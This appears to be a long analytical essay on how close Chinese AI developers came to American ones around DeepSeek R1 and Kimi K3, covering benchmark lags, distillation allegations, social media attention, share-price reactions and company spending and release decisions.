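All these measures compare models that outsiders can test, but companies usually have newer ones in development. The strongest example is o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024, a month before R1. OpenAI gave safety researchers access at that point but did not release the model to the public until April 2025. The April version scores 146.8 in Epoch AI's December 2025 table, more than 7 points above R1.

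If the December version was about as good, R1 trailed o3, the best American model then known, by about six months of progress, twice its distance from o1. Comparisons of R1 with o1 measured the gap between released products. The comparison with o3, whose results OpenAI had already published, was at least as relevant to who would lead next. DeepSeek may also have had unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories remains unknown.

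R1's open release made the gap between products look especially small, because OpenAI's best model remained out of reach.

### Scores on familiar questions

A narrow gap on published tests may widen on new problems. Models learn from most of the public internet, which contains many benchmark questions and variations on them. As *The best Chinese LLMs offer* explains, a score of 89% on such a test does not mean an 89% chance of solving a new problem of the same kind. The essay suggests that Chinese models' scores may drop more than American ones' when the questions are new, citing 01.AI's model Yi, whose score fell on fresh data. One model is weak evidence about a country's industry, and American developers face the same suspicion. Stanford HAI records that in 2025 critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

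People argued about the gap again when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026. Its published results looked level with those of American models between one and seven weeks old. scaling01 argues that these results overstate how close Kimi K3 was, and that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the headline scores.

These doubts make changes on a fixed test more trustworthy than the size of the gap on any given day. They apply less to R1's launch, because Arena voters rated R1 level with o1 on questions they wrote themselves, which DeepSeek could not have trained on in advance.

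### What distillation would mean for the gap

The dispute over distillation raises the question of whether Chinese companies could stay this close without access to American models. In January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later answered that any such text in its data came from ordinary web pages. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and four other Chinese companies had bought subscriptions to American models in bulk and trained on the models' answers.

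*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the agencies' claims that the companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024 and that this had allowed DeepSeek to understate its $5.6 million training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's own scientific work. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's explanation about web pages is at best incomplete, because buying subscriptions in bulk is deliberate.

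A model that learned to solve equations from another model's answers can still solve equations, so distillation would leave the scores valid but change what they predict. A student model needs a teacher that already exists, so a company that relied on distillation could stay close behind the leader for years without being able to overtake it. Close scores would then not mean near-parity in the contest models' sense. The leader could also widen the gap by cutting off access to its model, which would make obstruction more attractive.

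Efficiency is the main rival explanation. Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had made attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others, about ten times more efficient. He attributed the gain to the shortage of chips. American laboratories had more computing power and so had less reason to look for such gains. A follower that had found better methods would not need to learn from the leader and could one day overtake it.

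Chinese models on Epoch AI's index have never been less than four months behind American ones. One would expect that lag if Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American models, but also if they read American papers and rebuilt the methods themselves. The timing of releases therefore does not show which they did, and the same company could have done both.

R1 provides some evidence that DeepSeek did not simply copy American models. DeepSeek could not have collected o1's hidden intermediate steps by subscribing, and R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples. American outputs may have improved V3, but they are an unlikely source of the reasoning method. It is still unclear how much later Chinese models depend on copying. The best test would be how well they perform on new questions after American companies have closed the accounts used to collect outputs.

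The gap can be small enough to matter commercially even if it depends on distillation. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of the engineering tasks his company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. So customers with ordinary work may see the two countries as level while researchers do not.

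### What observers believed

Published opinions from early 2025 suggest that even specialists had underrated China. *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025) quotes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, as saying that many people, himself included, "got this wrong", referring to China's ability to produce breakthroughs at the forefront of the field. Yet Ding also said that he saw the gap closing in autumn 2024, particularly among open models. The two remarks are consistent if he had noticed that Chinese models were improving but had not expected one to match a new American method so soon.

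Gordon adds that few long-term observers of the Chinese economy were surprised, since Chinese companies had caught up in solar panels and electric cars in much the same way. The most surprised were people who had paid little attention to Chinese AI, including many American executives. Ding and Gordon both spoke two months after the event, so hindsight may have made it seem more predictable than it was. Neither gives an estimate in months to compare with Epoch AI's.

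Inaccurate beliefs about the gap persisted into September 2026, when Osmonbekov wrote that Stanford had put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's. The lead over DeepSeek's model was 5.5%, and the 2.7% figure was the lead over ByteDance's.

#### Attention on Bluesky

The dates of social media posts can show when different groups noticed DeepSeek. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) studied 17 groups of users on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Six were communities interested in AI, from researchers to artists who oppose it, and eleven were academic disciplines. Huynh and colleagues found the groups through "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts compiled by users. They recorded who followed whom and searched posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for "deepseek" or "deep seek".

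A user counted as active for 24 hours after each such post. Huynh and colleagues fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology, in which people can take up a subject for two reasons: they hear of it from outside, or accounts they follow are posting about it. For each group they estimated how far the outside rate rose on 27 January above its level in a quiet period. They also estimated how strongly talk spread within the group:

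$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which posting spreads across one link between users, $\gamma$ is the rate at which users lose interest, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how strongly the network amplifies activity. Talk can grow without further news when the value is above 1, but below 1 it dies out unless outside news sustains it.

| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Outside rate on 27 January, as a multiple of normal | $R_0$ at the peak |
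|---|---|---|---|
| General AI interest | 21.1% | 52 | 1.43 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 | 1.03 |
| Political science | 4.0% | 110 | 1.28 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 | 1.40 |

In almost every group with enough data, activity peaked around midday on 28 January, more than a week after R1's release. Users counted as active for a full day after posting, so the busiest period of posting began on the 27th. Only the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, showed a small earlier rise after 20 January.

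Posting about DeepSeek on 27 January rose least among AI researchers, to 19 times normal, probably because they were already discussing it. It rose most among sociologists and anthropologists, to 505 times normal, although fewer than 3% of them posted about it at all.

The volume of discussion is a poor guide to how much people learned. Activists for and against AI responded almost equally to the outside news, at about 110 times normal. But $R_0$ was 1.81 among supporters and 1.08 among opponents, and the supporters' discussion grew larger and peaked later. In Huynh and colleagues' model, conversation within each group caused the difference.

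The study measures attention and cannot show what users believed about the gap. A post about DeepSeek might be about Nvidia's share price or privacy, or it might be a joke. The groups also contain unusually prominent users, and the model has known faults. It overestimates the number of participants in the general AI group by a factor of 2.4. It also allows for outside news only on 27 January, so it treats the early response to R1's release as spread between users. The dates of the peaks are more reliable than the estimates of how talk spread because they depend less on the model.

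Posts about DeepSeek soon fell to a low level and stayed there until August 2026, when the data end. Chinese models improved a great deal in that time, and Lea's estimate of the gap shrank from 15% to 9% in the first months of 2026, but there was no burst of attention as large as the one in January 2025.

### How much R1 should have changed an informed view

By 19 January 2025, the day before R1's release, people who followed the field closely already knew that Chinese models had nearly matched American ones on several standard benchmarks. V3's technical report, with its cost figure, had been public for more than three weeks. OpenAI had shown with o1-preview in September 2024 that training a model to reason worked, and with o3 in December that the approach could go further.

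R1 came sooner than an observer might have expected. Epoch AI later calculated that Chinese companies took an average of seven months to match an American advance. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, so an observer who assumed that lag would have expected a Chinese equivalent around 12 April 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, nearly twelve weeks earlier.

Treating R1 as typical of future models would have cut the expected lag from seven months to four, while treating it as one new observation would have changed the estimate much less. If the estimate rested on five earlier cases that averaged seven months, adding a sixth of four months would lower it to six and a half. The seven-month figure comes from hindsight, and someone who had expected a lag of a year or more had reason to revise further. But later events favour the smaller revision, because the gap in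 points on Epoch AI's index had more than doubled by the end of 2025.

R1 also gave good reason to expect any lead in reasoning models to be short, because DeepSeek had published a method that others could follow. This does not mean that China had caught up, since a leader whose advances are each matched within a few months may still stay ahead if it keeps making new ones.

The timing of American companies' spending plans can indicate what they were responding to. In the Tullock contest, spending rises most when a distant follower becomes a serious one, which happened during 2024 according to the measured scores. American companies that tracked the scores should therefore have raised their planned spending before R1. If they raised it only in February 2025, they were probably responding to the sudden change in beliefs about the gap.

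## What share prices show about investors' reading

Investors who misjudge a company lose money, so share prices are a useful record of what they believed about R1. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and it lost about $589 billion in market value. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* puts the loss across all American public markets at roughly $1 trillion, so Nvidia accounted for more than half.

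### Which shares fell

Most of the figures below come from Taboga, who measured price changes over one trading session, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. The figure for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, comes from Understanding AI. The figures for Apple, the power companies and the nuclear fund come from Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*.

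| Group | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −17.0%, TSMC −12%, Philadelphia semiconductor index −9.1% |
| Power | Vistra −28%, GE Vernova −21.5%, Constellation Energy −20.8%, uranium and nuclear fund −11.1% |
| American technology | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.3% |
| Chinese technology | Alibaba +2.9%, Tencent +1.4%, Xiaomi +0.7% |
| Broad indices | Nasdaq 100 −3.0%, S&P 500 −1.5% |

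Companies that supply data centres with chips or electricity lost the most. Power shares had risen strongly over the previous year, partly because investors expected data centres to need a lot of electricity. Utilities with less to lose from a slowdown, such as Southern and Duke Energy, rose that day. In Australia, the losses were mostly in data centres and uranium, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*.

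Large American "value" companies, whose shares are cheap relative to their earnings or assets, gained 1.69%. Chinese shares linked to AI also rose. Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) gives the example of Merit Interactive, which had built DeepSeek's model into its marketing business and whose shares rose by their exchange's daily limit.

### From prices to beliefs

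A share's price is roughly the profits that investors expect from the company, discounted for delay and risk. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a share price can change because of expected profits or because of discounting. Interest rates are unlikely to explain the fall on 27 January. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, reported that American bond yields dropped as investors looked for safety, and lower yields on their own would have raised share prices. Investors must have expected lower profits from chip and power companies, or seen those profits as riskier.

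Much of what AI developers spend becomes revenue for chip makers, so chip share prices give a rough forecast of developers' effort. Investors who thought that R1 had made the race closer, and that a closer race would raise spending, should have bought Nvidia. Under prediction 3, cheaper progress doesn't cut total spending, because developers put the savings into more compute. If investors had believed that, Nvidia's price should have stayed about the same. Instead they sold both chip and power shares, which fits an expectation that AI would need less compute and developers would spend less on it.

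A reader of Understanding AI suggested another mechanism, which was that DeepSeek's success with a limited number of older Nvidia chips made the newest ones look overpriced. That could lower Nvidia's profit on each chip without reducing the amount of computing. But it would not explain the fall in power companies' shares, since data centres need electricity whatever Nvidia charges.

The contest model also predicts that a closer rival lowers the leader's expected winnings, while a larger market raises them. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in January 2025. Shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell by about 1% on average, slightly less than the S&P 500. These four companies sell AI services and pay for the computing behind them, so a cheaper method could force down their prices but also reduces their costs. The fall in their shares is not clear evidence that investors thought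 the American leaders had lost ground.

Nvidia's share price could have fallen 17% even if investors thought a drop in spending was possible but not certain. Suppose an investor had expected the boom to continue and now saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's profits would be half as large in every future year. One third of one half is about 17%, so this investor would value the shares about 17% lower. Strong sales afterwards would show that the feared outcome did not happen, but the investor might still have been right to worry.

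### What happened to chip sales and token use

Nvidia's revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga presents these figures alongside estimates of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. The four American developers in the table are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

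| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of four American developers, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use on OpenRouter grew about 109-fold in eighteen months. Use of the four developers' closed models grew 39-fold, even as they lost most of their share. These figures overstate the whole market's growth, because the site itself was growing, and the closed models' loss of share, because the site attracts customers who switch easily to cheaper models. Still, the direction fits Nvidia's sales.

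If the price of a token falls to a tenth of what it was, total spending on tokens rises only if customers buy more than ten times as many. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox. Understanding AI predicted it within days of the sell-off, arguing that demand for computing had grown through sixty years of falling costs. Reasoning models add to the effect because they give better answers when they write more tokens, so cheaper tokens encourage longer reasoning.

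Other observers doubted early on that the sell-off was justified. Brian Colello, a Morningstar strategist quoted by Hansen and Alpert, thought that technology companies would keep buying all the chips they could get because demand still exceeded supply. In *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, published on 28 January, Confino (2025) reported the view that the reaction was "overdone". The Brussels think tank Bruegel later wrote that markets had concluded "somewhat prematurely" that R1 undermined the case for heavy investment in computing.

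The later figures contradict the belief that cheaper models would shrink spending on chips, and they support prediction 3. But prediction 3 only requires spending to hold steady, and Nvidia's revenue nearly doubled, so something else must have raised it, such as a larger market for AI or a closer race. Chip sales don't show what the cause was, or how much Nvidia would have sold if DeepSeek had not released R1.

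### Separating the news from the market

Taboga's figures are plain price changes. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, the change in a price between two dates reflects all the information that arrived in between. An event study tries to isolate one piece of news by estimating what a share would have done without it. The researcher takes several months of earlier prices and measures how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on day $t$ is the part that this relationship does not explain:

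$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_t$ is the share's return, $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return, $\beta$ is the share's usual sensitivity to the market, and $\alpha$ is its average daily return when the market is flat. If Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the market (an illustrative number) and $\alpha$ was close to zero, a 1.5% fall in the market would imply a 3% fall in Nvidia. The other 14 points of Nvidia's fall would be abnormal. The total reaction is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window.

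This adjustment removes the effect of news that affects all companies. Investors were waiting that week for a Federal Reserve announcement and results from Apple, Tesla, Meta and Microsoft. Dataconomy's *How DeepSeek triggered Nasdaq 4.5 percent drop, Dow's 430-point slide* (2025) adds that President Trump had threatened Colombia with 25% tariffs and then suspended them. But the adjustment cannot remove the effect of other chip news, which also moves chip shares more than the market. It can also remove part of DeepSeek's own effect, since Nvidia is large enough to have caused a good part of the market's fall.

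Taboga makes no adjustment and calls his figures descriptive. He warns that other news may have added to the effect of the releases or hidden part of it, so the effect could be smaller or larger than the falls in share prices.

#### Studies that make the adjustment

In a preliminary working paper, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) finds that shares in AI providers and hardware makers fell by an average of 4.6% over the six sessions from 21 to 28 January, after adjusting for the market, company size and the difference between value and growth shares. This group includes Nvidia, six other large technology companies and all listed American companies in the computer and electronics industries. Those that had talked about generative AI in earlier calls with investors lost more.

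Zhao also studied American companies outside this group, which might use AI but do not supply it. Companies that had discussed generative AI in investor calls gained 1.2% relative to those that had not. Zhao estimates the gain at about $200 billion across 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost on 27 January. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money, and it did not reverse over the following month. Investors apparently expected cheap, downloadable models to move profits from AI's suppliers to its customers.

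The fall in chip shares was unusual for a model release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases by American and Chinese developers and finds that shares with more exposure to AI usually do better than others around the release dates.

Studies of bond prices can pool many releases, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell around 30 releases by American developers. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models and found that long-term yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones. Among the 23 open releases, he found no meaningful difference between Chinese developers and others, or between models near the frontier and models far behind it. If the pattern is real, bond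 investors were responding to free availability more than to China's progress. Björkegren's results for technology shares were too noisy to show whether shareholders did the same.

#### Chinese shares in the following weeks

*Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* (Li, 2025) applied the market adjustment to 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China. In the 20 trading days after R1's release, Chinese suppliers of computing power gained 28.7% more than expected, while companies that build AI applications lost 1.4%. Chinese investors therefore bought the kind of company that American investors sold. They may have expected more spending on AI in China, or a shift towards Chinese chips and servers.

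The evidence is weak, however. When Li used a different market index, the average result for all 152 companies went from a gain of 3.6% to a loss of 4.2%. He also counted each company once for every day of the window, which produced 3,192 observations and made the results look far more certain than they are. A better statistical analysis may well still find a large gain for computing suppliers, but the size of that gain depends on the choice of index.

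### Whether DeepSeek caused the fall

The newsletter Understanding AI argued at the time that DeepSeek was probably not the main cause of the sell-off on 27 January. DeepSeek's models ran on Nvidia chips, so their success was not obviously bad for Nvidia, and R1 had been out for a week. The newsletter thought it more likely that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which he announced later that day. TSMC's 12% fall fits this theory, as does the absence of a second sell-off after the announcement, but the newsletter conceded that it could not prove it.

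American exchanges were closed for a holiday on 20 January, so the sell-off on 27 January came in only the fifth trading session after R1's release. It followed the weekend when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on Apple's American chart. According to Zhao, American Google searches for DeepSeek peaked on 28 January, while Huynh and colleagues date the peak of mainstream public attention to 27 January. The timing of the sell-off would make sense if investors learned of R1 when the public did.

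The pattern of gains and losses also counts against the tariff theory. Apple relies on TSMC for its own chips, yet its shares rose. A tariff on Taiwanese chips does little to explain why Australian uranium shares fell, and nothing to explain why shares in a Chinese marketing company that used DeepSeek's model jumped. Zhao ran a check that replaced companies that had discussed AI with companies that had discussed tariffs, and found no significant effect. But that check covered companies that use AI, so it doesn't show how much expected tariffs contributed to chip makers' losses.

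DeepSeek was probably the main cause of the fall in share prices. But by then the cost figure that alarmed investors had been public for a month, and specialists had been testing R1 for a week. If prices moved only when the app became famous, they reflect investors' hurried judgments and are weaker evidence of what well-informed people believed about demand for compute.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

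Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 provides a second observation. Investors compared the release with the previous year's "DeepSeek moment", according to Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg. Taboga measured the market reaction over two sessions, from the close on 15 July to that on 17 July.

| Share or index | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
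|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | n/a | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga attributes the difference to price. OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

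Even that difference overstated the saving, because K3 generated about twice as many tokens as a typical model. The testing company Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of tests on K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it spent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Running them on xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5 cost only $640. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compares. Its release therefore gave investors little reason to think AI had become cheaper to produce, but it showed that one more company could sell a model near the frontier.

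A new competitor most hurts companies that sell the same product and little else. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had a similar niche. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but earn their money from many other businesses, and their shares hardly moved.

The Tullock contest gives a similar result. With $n$ equal players competing for a prize $V$, each has an expected profit of $V/n^2$. If the prize is 100, adding a sixth player cuts the expected profit of each of the original five by 31%, from 4.0 to 2.8, while total spending rises slightly. The theory therefore predicts heavy losses for rival developers and little change for their suppliers.

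American technology companies also did worse than in January 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost 3.8% on average, more than twice the fall in the S&P 500, and Alphabet and Meta fell further than Nvidia. Futures linked to the unlisted shares of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, though they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may be unreliable. These falls are closer to what the contest model predicts when a rival catches up with the leader.

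#### Other news in the same week

The July figures are harder to interpret than those for January 2025 because other factors may also have affected share prices. Taboga lists company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Vedomosti adds high share valuations and growing doubts about whether AI investment would pay off.

Chip shares were already falling before the release. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a fall of about 10% for the week. Taboga's figure for Thursday and Friday is 5.8%, which leaves about 4.5% for Monday to Wednesday. According to VietTimes' *Mô hình AI của Trung Quốc gây chấn động*, the semiconductor index fell 1.63% on Friday 17 July, so it must have lost about 4.2% on Thursday.

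Taboga dates the release to that Thursday, but *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) dates it to Friday. If K3 came out on Friday morning in Beijing, it came after American exchanges had closed for Thursday and after most of the week's fall in American chip shares. The reaction in Asia is easier to link to K3. On Friday an index of Asian chip makers fell by more than 6%, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost about 9%.

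Investors also described their fears much as they had in January 2025. One fund manager told VietTimes that American companies might switch to cheaper Chinese models, which would reduce sales at OpenAI and Anthropic and lead them to buy fewer chips. Taboga's view that K3 was a different kind of news is based on which shares fell most, and the confounding events make that comparison uncertain.

Experience may also explain why Nvidia's shares fell less the second time. Investors who sold in January 2025 had since seen Nvidia's revenue nearly double. Another fund manager told VietTimes that K3 was not a second DeepSeek, because people already expected Chinese models to keep improving. Share prices respond only to surprises, so K3 could have moved Nvidia's shares less than R1 did even if it had been just as cheap.

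Within days of the release, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. On Monday 20 July, shares in the Chinese chip maker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4%. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* attributes the rise to expectations that competition between developers would increase spending on infrastructure. Contest models predict that investors would have responded the same way to a closer race in January 2025, and Li's figures suggest that some investors in China did.

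## What companies did with spending, releases and safety rules

Companies' decisions are better evidence of a race than share prices are, as long as the decisions came after the news. Alarm over R1 broke out on Monday 27 January 2025. Anything companies had announced by the previous Friday, including some of the largest American investments of the year, cannot have been a response to it.

### Spending plans before and after the alarm

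The biggest investment plan was Stargate, a new company set up to build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) appeared on 21 January, one day after R1. Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and building had already begun in Texas. A project this large could not have been arranged in a day, and The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer of the same name. Mercer and colleagues mention speculation that DeepSeek timed R1 to take attention away from Stargate, but add that it may simply have wanted to finish before the Chinese new year.

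Capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips, was also climbing before R1. In November 2024, UBS's *Tech earnings underline robust AI growth* forecast that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would spend $222 billion that year, 50% more than in 2023. The companies had already promised more for 2025. Platformonomics (2024) quotes Alphabet as expecting another increase, though probably a smaller one in percentage terms. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expected "significant growth again in 2025", according to CFO Dive.

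The next table compares each company's statements before the alarm with those on its first earnings call after it. Microsoft's plans for 2026 date from October 2025, Meta's from January 2026, and the other two companies' from July 2026.

| Company | Before 27 January 2025 | Next earnings call | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion for the year to June 2025 | Flat quarterly spending until June, then slower growth | 45% growth in the year to June 2026 |
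| Meta | $60–65 billion for 2025 | $60–65 billion for 2025 | Up to $135 billion |
| Alphabet | An increase; analysts expected about $58 billion | About $75 billion for 2025 | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | More than in 2024 | Over $100 billion for 2025 | About $220 billion |

Microsoft's $80 billion figure comes from Constellation Research's *Meta plans to end 2025 with 1.3 million GPUs*, and Microsoft's later growth figure comes from UBS's *Tech earnings point to sustained AI demand*. *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks* (Nolan, 2025) reported Meta's plan on 24 January, and *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) gives Meta's plan for 2026. The 2026 figures for Alphabet and Amazon come from SiliconANGLE and Fortune.

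Microsoft and Amazon planned to keep spending at their current rate. On 29 January Microsoft told investors that it would spend about as much in each of the next two quarters as it had in the last one, $22.6 billion. Amazon had spent $26.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024, and GeekWire explains that Amazon's plan to spend "more than $100 billion" meant keeping up that pace for a year. Meta repeated the spending figure it had given the week before.

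Alphabet's $75 billion plan fits what the company had said in October, although it looks like an exception because RTÉ reports that it was 29% more than Wall Street expected. Alphabet's spending rose by 63% in 2024, from $32.2 billion to $52.5 billion, and the plan would raise it by a further 43%, a smaller percentage increase. In Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*, on 4 February, the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, presented the figure as the increase she had already mentioned. Fortune (2025) also describes Meta's plan as "well above estimates", and Meta published that plan before the alarm.

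The four companies' spending guidance after R1 totaled between $315 billion and $320 billion. A Morgan Stanley analyst had forecast more than $300 billion in November 2024, according to *Hyperscalers' massive 2025 capex hike for AI means big wins for NVIDIA* (2024). The plans were at most about 7% above that forecast. In the Tullock contest, spending rises by 39% when the leader's advantage falls from 4 to 2, and by 12.5% when it falls from 2 to 1. The companies' first reaction to R1 was smaller than either increase and may have been zero.

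Spending later exceeded what companies had planned before January 2025, as Prediction 1 requires, by more than a third in the first year. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies spent $410 billion in 2025 and, as of their first-quarter results, planned to spend 77% more in 2026.

The companies raised spending in steps over the following months, though, and attributed the increases to customer demand. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped its forecast of slower spending growth, citing demand and a growing stock of signed contracts. Alphabet raised its 2025 spending plan again the same month and, according to UBS, expected a further increase in 2026 because of strong demand from cloud customers. In a contest model, this growth in demand means a larger prize. R1 may have helped enlarge the prize by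 making AI cheaper to use, but that is a different cause from a narrower gap between the US and China.

These totals are only a rough measure of effort in AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, and Meta said most of its 2025 spending would go to its core business of social media and advertising.

### What executives said about DeepSeek

All four companies held earnings calls within ten days of the sell-off, and DeepSeek came up on each. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that DeepSeek had made "some real innovations", some of which OpenAI had also found while building o1. He added that people would use more tokens as they became cheaper. Andy Jassy of Amazon told investors that when a technology becomes cheaper, companies build things they could not afford before and end up spending more in total. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet also expected falling costs to make new uses practical, and said that two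 of Google's models were at least as efficient as nearly any other available, including DeepSeek's.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mentioned national rivalry in connection with openness. According to the transcript in Fortune (2025), he expected one open-source standard to spread worldwide and thought it important for the United States that the standard be American. Oreskovic (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg* that he told investors it was too early to have a strong opinion about what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending. He also hoped to copy some of DeepSeek's methods.

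The executives had an obvious motive to sound calm, since chip shares had just collapsed and their shareholders wanted to know whether the budgets still made sense. But some of what they said is hard to explain as salesmanship. Microsoft had close to $300 billion in signed contracts to fulfil, and Alphabet had ended 2024 with more demand for its cloud services than it could meet. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, pointed out that the power and buildings then coming into use reflected three years of investment, so the January sell-off could do little to change how much computing power was available that spring.

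Nadella also said that a company should avoid buying too much of anything at one time because chips and software improve so quickly. In the simple contest model, cheaper progress leads each side to spend its savings immediately on more compute. The model leaves out that a company can also gain by waiting if it expects prices to keep falling.

### Releases and prices

Companies can move a release date in a week, but they need years to adjust spending on data centres. On 27 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on the social network X and promised to "pull up some releases". This is the most direct statement by an American company that it would speed up because of DeepSeek. The table compares this promise with what OpenAI then did.

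| OpenAI's action | Date | Had OpenAI announced it before 27 January? |
|---|---|---|
| Release of o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Yes, on 20 December, for about the end of January |
| Free access to o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Yes, on 23 January, three days after R1 |
| Fuller view of o3-mini's reasoning | 6 February 2025 | No |
| Release of o3 | 16 April 2025 | Yes, for shortly after o3-mini |
| Open-weight GPT-OSS models | 5 August 2025 | No |

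The dates do not support Mercer and colleagues' claim that o3-mini was a response to DeepSeek. On 17 January, before R1 was released, Altman wrote that o3-mini was finished and would come out in a couple of weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later. OpenAI had meant to follow it quickly with o3, but said in February that it would not release o3 separately, then reversed that decision in April. If R1 sped up o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model, the effect was too small to offset the delays.

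OpenAI's decision to show users more of its model's reasoning, ten days after the alarm over R1, is better evidence. The company had hidden those steps partly to stop competitors from training on them, but users liked being able to read R1's reasoning.

Prices fell too. Mercer and colleagues noted in early February that OpenAI had cut its prices twice within days. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, down from $12 for o1-mini, which o3-mini replaced. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, to $8. Competition from DeepSeek probably contributed, but prices were already falling before R1. Nadella told investors that software improvements typically cut the cost of running models tenfold in each cycle, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had been lowering the prices of GPT models for years. Nobody has separated R1's effect from that trend.

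Some American companies adopted the follower's product. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was adding R1 to its cloud service by 29 January, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's Q2 AI Business Soars but Cloud, Guidance Disappoint*. A company that rents out computing power earns money whichever model its customers use, so its interests differ from those of a company that sells only models.

#### Open-weight models from American companies

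Taboga treats OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as the American answer to open Chinese models. Of the three companies, only OpenAI changed course, because it had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Google had already released the first Gemma models in February 2024, and Nvidia was also publishing Nemotron weights that year.

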